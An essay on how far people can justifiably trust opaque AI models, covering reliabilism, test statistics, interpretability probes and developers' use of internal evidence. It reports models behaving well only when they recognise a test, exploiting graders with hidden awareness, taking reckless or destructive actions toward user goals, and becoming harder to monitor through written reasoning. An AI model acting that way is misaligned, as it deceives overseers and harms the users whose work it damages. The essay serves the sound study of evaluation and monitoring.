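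Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't inspect that process. In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied it to computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to check by hand. They called their view computational reliabilism, and Durán and Karin Jongsma later extended it to medical AI. On this view, people can have grounds to trust a program without following its computation. Those grounds include tests of the software and its results, checks that small changes don't greatly alter the results, the history of similar programs, and expert judgment.

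Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks, but denies that a track record alone is enough. The record of deep learning in general can't justify relying on a network, because nobody sees the many failed attempts to train a good model. The record of a particular model comes from test data that resemble its training data, and networks that do equally well on those data can behave very differently in use. In many fields, extreme cases are also much more common than in a bell curve, so even a large test set can miss most of them.

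Duede then argues that trust in a deep network cannot be justified in the same way as trust in instruments, simulations or human experts. People relied on thermometers and telescopes long before they could explain them. Once tests had established the conditions under which a thermometer works, people could rely on it in those conditions because mercury always expands in the same way. Scientists know which equations a simulation solves and why the method works, and experts can examine the reasons for another expert's claim. According to Duede, a deep network has no direct physical link to what it predicts, nobody knows what rules it has learned, and nobody can examine its reasons. Duede concludes that trust in networks needs a new kind of justification, and sees experiments on the networks themselves as a promising but immature source of it.

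A trained network is more like a thermometer than it first appears, because its weights are fixed and it responds to the same input in the same way. But people lack a reason to expect the network to behave well between the tested inputs. A thermometer that is right at 10 and 30 degrees will be about right at 20, whereas GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers and still fail with chickens, ducks and geese. Duede's argument also weakens computational reliabilism less than it weakens trust based only on a score, because Durán and Formanek never relied on the score alone.

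In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) defends trust without full transparency against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who argues that nobody can take proper responsibility for the workings of an opaque system. Peters replies that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan, describe her training and cite her past accuracy. But she can't show that nothing else influenced her diagnosis, and if trust required that, we couldn't trust any scientist.

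Peters does not think reliability is enough, though, and says developers should also have AI experts validate the model, work with scientists on its design, monitor and constrain it, and supply explanations that are "sufficiently faithful" to its processing. How faithful they must be depends on the stakes, and trust comes in degrees. This is a sensible standard for relying on a model, but the explanations Peters has in mind mostly show which features of an input mattered. A map that highlights the plaques doesn't show which neurons in the model detected them, so a model could meet the standard even if no claim about its components had been tested.

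### What 300 correct answers show

Suppose a model answers 300 questions without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on less than about 1% of cases. When no case fails, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases, so a limit of one failure in a million would take about three million cases without a failure.

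The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If the 300 questions are ten wordings of each of thirty facts, and the model gets either all ten wordings of a fact right or all ten wrong, there are only thirty independent cases and the limit rises to about 10%.

It also assumes that the questions in use come from the same source as the test questions. Suppose 2% of them are of a kind the test never included, and the model gets all of those wrong. The failure rate in use could be almost 3%, and testing the model on more questions from the original source would not reveal this, however many were added.

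### When the inside matters

The opposing view is that people sometimes need to know the mechanism, such as when conditions change, because a record without failures doesn't show which changes will do harm. For example, researchers who had found the CLIP neurons that respond to both pictures of a thing and its written name could predict that a paper label would fool the model.

Knowing the mechanism can also help testers decide where to look for rare but serious errors. A failure that occurs once in a thousand cases has a 74% chance of not appearing among 300, and waiting for three million cases may be impossible. The proposed circuit for the task with Mary and John implied that repeating both names might cause errors, and doing so made GPT-2 choose the wrong name far more often.

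Someone who wants to edit or monitor a component needs evidence about that component. A model may also behave well only when someone is testing it, in which case test questions are never quite like the questions in use. Barez and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' aims but doesn't, as a failure that standard behavioural methods don't handle robustly.

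These are good reasons to examine a model's mechanisms, but the findings are seldom precise enough to replace testing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes interpretability as good at qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise". The circuit for Mary and John correctly indicated which sentences would cause trouble, but it wrongly implied that the model would do no better than chance on them.

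### Evidence from outside the model

The missing evidence may also lie outside the model. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning about the world from an opaque model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models.

Sullivan argues that ignorance of a model's workings can be harmless, using the example of a climate model that has to calculate factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A programmer can write this calculation in at least two ways, which run quite differently inside the computer. Both give the same number, so a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one the model uses.

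Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model is the reverse case. Anyone can follow its one rule, but seeing every step of a mechanism does not reduce link uncertainty. When Schelling published the model, no evidence showed that preferences about neighbours cause segregation in real cities, and limited evidence came only years later. Until then, Sullivan says, the model could explain how segregation might arise but not why it does.

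Link uncertainty mostly affects the claim that a component tracks something in the world, since examining a model's internals can't reveal that Myanmar's government has moved. But Sullivan's argument is about understanding the world through a model, so the internals can still matter for other purposes. We can't use that argument to determine what a component does. We also need a fairly good idea of what a component responds to before we can look for evidence connecting it to the world.

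### Matching the evidence to the claim

The four claims that go by the name of trust need different evidence, and each can seem to pass when it shouldn't.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Commonest false pass | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Correct outputs on independent cases like those in use | The test data contain the same shortcut as the training data | Data that other people collected under different conditions |
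| Contribution | The output changes when someone replaces the component's activity | The new value never occurs in normal runs, or it activates a dormant pathway | Values from ordinary runs, and a repeat without the part that later weights ignore |
| Job | Interventions change the output in the specific way the description implies | The component responds to something that usually accompanies the thing described | Cases where the two occur separately |
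| Tracking | Evidence from outside the model that the component follows the world | The component follows what people wrote before training ended | Facts that have changed since then, or that people often get wrong |

A particular use may depend on only some of these claims. A component can be a good indicator of something it doesn't cause, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though it has no effect on the fire.

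### A warning signal for false answers

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer factual questions, and 5% of the answers are false. To find a direction in the model's activations that helps identify false answers, an engineer collects answers that people have checked and fits a linear probe to the activations at the end of each one. The engineer then sends any new answer with a high probe score to a human checker.

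A probe is a reasonable first choice. Google DeepMind recommends probes as monitors because they reuse computation the model already does and so add very little of their own. It also points to research in which a purpose-built dataset produced the best probes so far for hallucinations, which are confident false statements. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same team's work, Nanda reports that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that simple probes and steering vectors beat them when the researcher already knows what to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that, contrary to the team's expectations, probes built on autoencoder features mostly did not cope better with new kinds of data.

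Say that on new questions the probe flags 80% of false answers and 10% of true ones. Among 10,000 answers, the numbers would be:

| | False answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 |

Only 30% of the answers the probe flags are false, but the share of false answers among those the probe doesn't flag is 1.2%, compared with 5% among all answers before flagging. That justifies using the probe to decide which answers to check, whatever the direction represents, as long as the questions stay similar. The engineer should still compare the probe with signals from outside the network, such as how often the model gives the same answer when asked again, because the direction adds nothing if one of those works equally well.

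The probe doesn't have to contribute to the answers either. But if the engineer wants to reduce false answers by removing the probe's direction from the activations, the engineer has to show that removing it makes answers more accurate, that removing random directions of the same size doesn't, and that the model hasn't simply started refusing to answer.

Calling the direction a "falsehood signal" is a claim about its job. A plausible rival is that it responds to obscure subjects, on which the model makes most of its mistakes. Both descriptions fit the figures above, so the engineer collects cases where they disagree:

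| New cases | If it signals falsehood | If it signals obscurity |
|---|---|---|
| False answers about familiar subjects | Most flagged | Few flagged |
| True answers about obscure subjects | Few flagged | Most flagged |

If the probe flags 25% of the false answers about familiar subjects and 60% of the true answers about obscure ones, the engineer should stop calling the direction a "falsehood signal", because it mostly tracks obscurity. The probe remains useful for ordinary questions, where obscurity and error go together, but nobody should rely on it to catch false answers about familiar subjects.

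Models sometimes give false answers to questions they can answer correctly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary work with 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature to draw attention heads away from the correct option, and suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. A probe fitted only to mistakes about obscure facts might well miss errors like these, so the engineer should test for them separately and avoid presenting the probe as a lie detector. Google DeepMind mentions a proof of concept for detecting deception, but says that simple approaches have significant conceptual problems.

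Finally, the probe can only use information that the model has. If all of the model's training text gives Yangon as the capital of Myanmar, the model may have no internal sign that the answer is out of date. The engineer can confirm this by testing the probe on facts that changed after training, and then require a recent source for any answer that could have changed.

The company can now use the probe to choose which answers to check, but it doesn't treat an unflagged answer as safe where one mistake could injure someone. It also doesn't train the model to lower the probe's score, because the model could learn to give false answers that the probe misses. Google DeepMind says that methods that use a model's internals in training break under enough pressure.

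### How developers use internal evidence

AI developers face the same decision with much more at stake, and their best-known success used a very simple tool. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Nanda describes how researchers corrected for this. They compared the model's activations on a prompt presenting the situation as a test with its activations on one presenting it as a real conversation. They subtracted the difference, a vector, from the model's activations while the alignment tests ran, and misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

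This shows that the perfect score was not evidence of perfect behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the true rate is 8%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say the method only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. Subtracting a vector can also disrupt a model in other ways, which would raise the measured rate. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size and comparing the results helps to separate this disruption from the effect of reduced awareness.

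Anthropic has since used more elaborate methods in pre-release audits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards descriptions only for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not for being faithful or readable, so the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that the model writing the descriptions can invent the thoughts people want to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which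 words. The independent checks answer these objections only for the cases they cover.

Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to examine Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to selected organisations in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks), lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to *Section 4b*, another summary in the set, an automated system monitored features linked to deception and awareness of testing in samples of the model's training transcripts.

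Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's account of the card, in coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% showed the model actively exploiting this. The model almost never mentioned it in writing.

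"Aware" is a strong word for this kind of evidence. If a feature for wrongdoing is active while a model deletes someone's files, that supports the claim that the model represents the action as wrong. Showing that this representation affects what the model does next requires an intervention. Still, the active feature is a good reason to investigate further.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would take a "pragmatic" approach. It now judges a method by whether it helps with a measurable task connected to safety. The team changed its approach partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately, without learning whether this made them more useful. The new approach suits claims about single incidents. If a model inserts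 a security flaw into important code, researchers can look for evidence that it meant to do so or was confused, which is much easier than proving that the model will never insert one.

One reader of the announcement objected to the change, arguing that scientific breakthroughs usually come from curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* similarly argues that measuring everything against simpler methods leaves only the work that improves a score. Both objections concern research strategy, and comparing a component with a simpler method is still the right test for someone deciding whether to use it now.

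Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has similarly shifted from seeking a complete account of models towards research likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that monitoring activations directly has become more urgent. This is a reason to develop such monitors, but it doesn't show that any existing one is accurate. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI also held talks with Goodfire about buying or working with the company.

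In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They treat mechanistic methods as one approach among several, to be combined with behavioural tests, and say it isn't clear that current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. The risks they list include false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding. A company with a probe labelled "falsehood" on its dashboard could easily develop this false confidence, even if the engineer who built the probe knew its limits.

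### When to withdraw trust

Retraining the model is the clearest reason to stop relying on a component until someone retests it. The company's probe is a list of weights fitted to one model's activations. After an update, the same weights may detect something else, even if the new model's answers are better. The engineer should refit the probe and repeat the tests with both obscure and familiar subjects, because a good score on ordinary questions would not show whether the old weakness had changed.

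A change in inputs is harder to notice, since nobody has touched the model. Suppose customers start asking more difficult questions and 20% of the answers are false, while the probe still flags 80% of false answers and 10% of true ones. Of 10,000 answers, the probe would leave 7,600 unflagged, and 400 of those would be false, which is 5.3% instead of 1.2%. An unflagged answer would be more than four times as likely to be false as before, even though the probe's error rates haven't changed.

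The company can detect this by checking a random sample of unflagged answers each month. At the original rate, a sample of 300 should include three or four false ones, and would include ten or more less than 1% of the time. If the company finds ten or more, it should stop relying on unflagged answers until it knows the cause.

A failed forecast counts against the particular claim that produced it. When the probe flagged true answers about obscure subjects, the claim about its function failed, but its results on ordinary questions remained valid. The engineer should also check that the human checkers labelled the answers correctly, since the mistake could be theirs. If an error would have serious consequences, it makes sense to stop using the component until this check is finished.

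Trust can also be withdrawn in part. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It cited uncertainty after recent incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.
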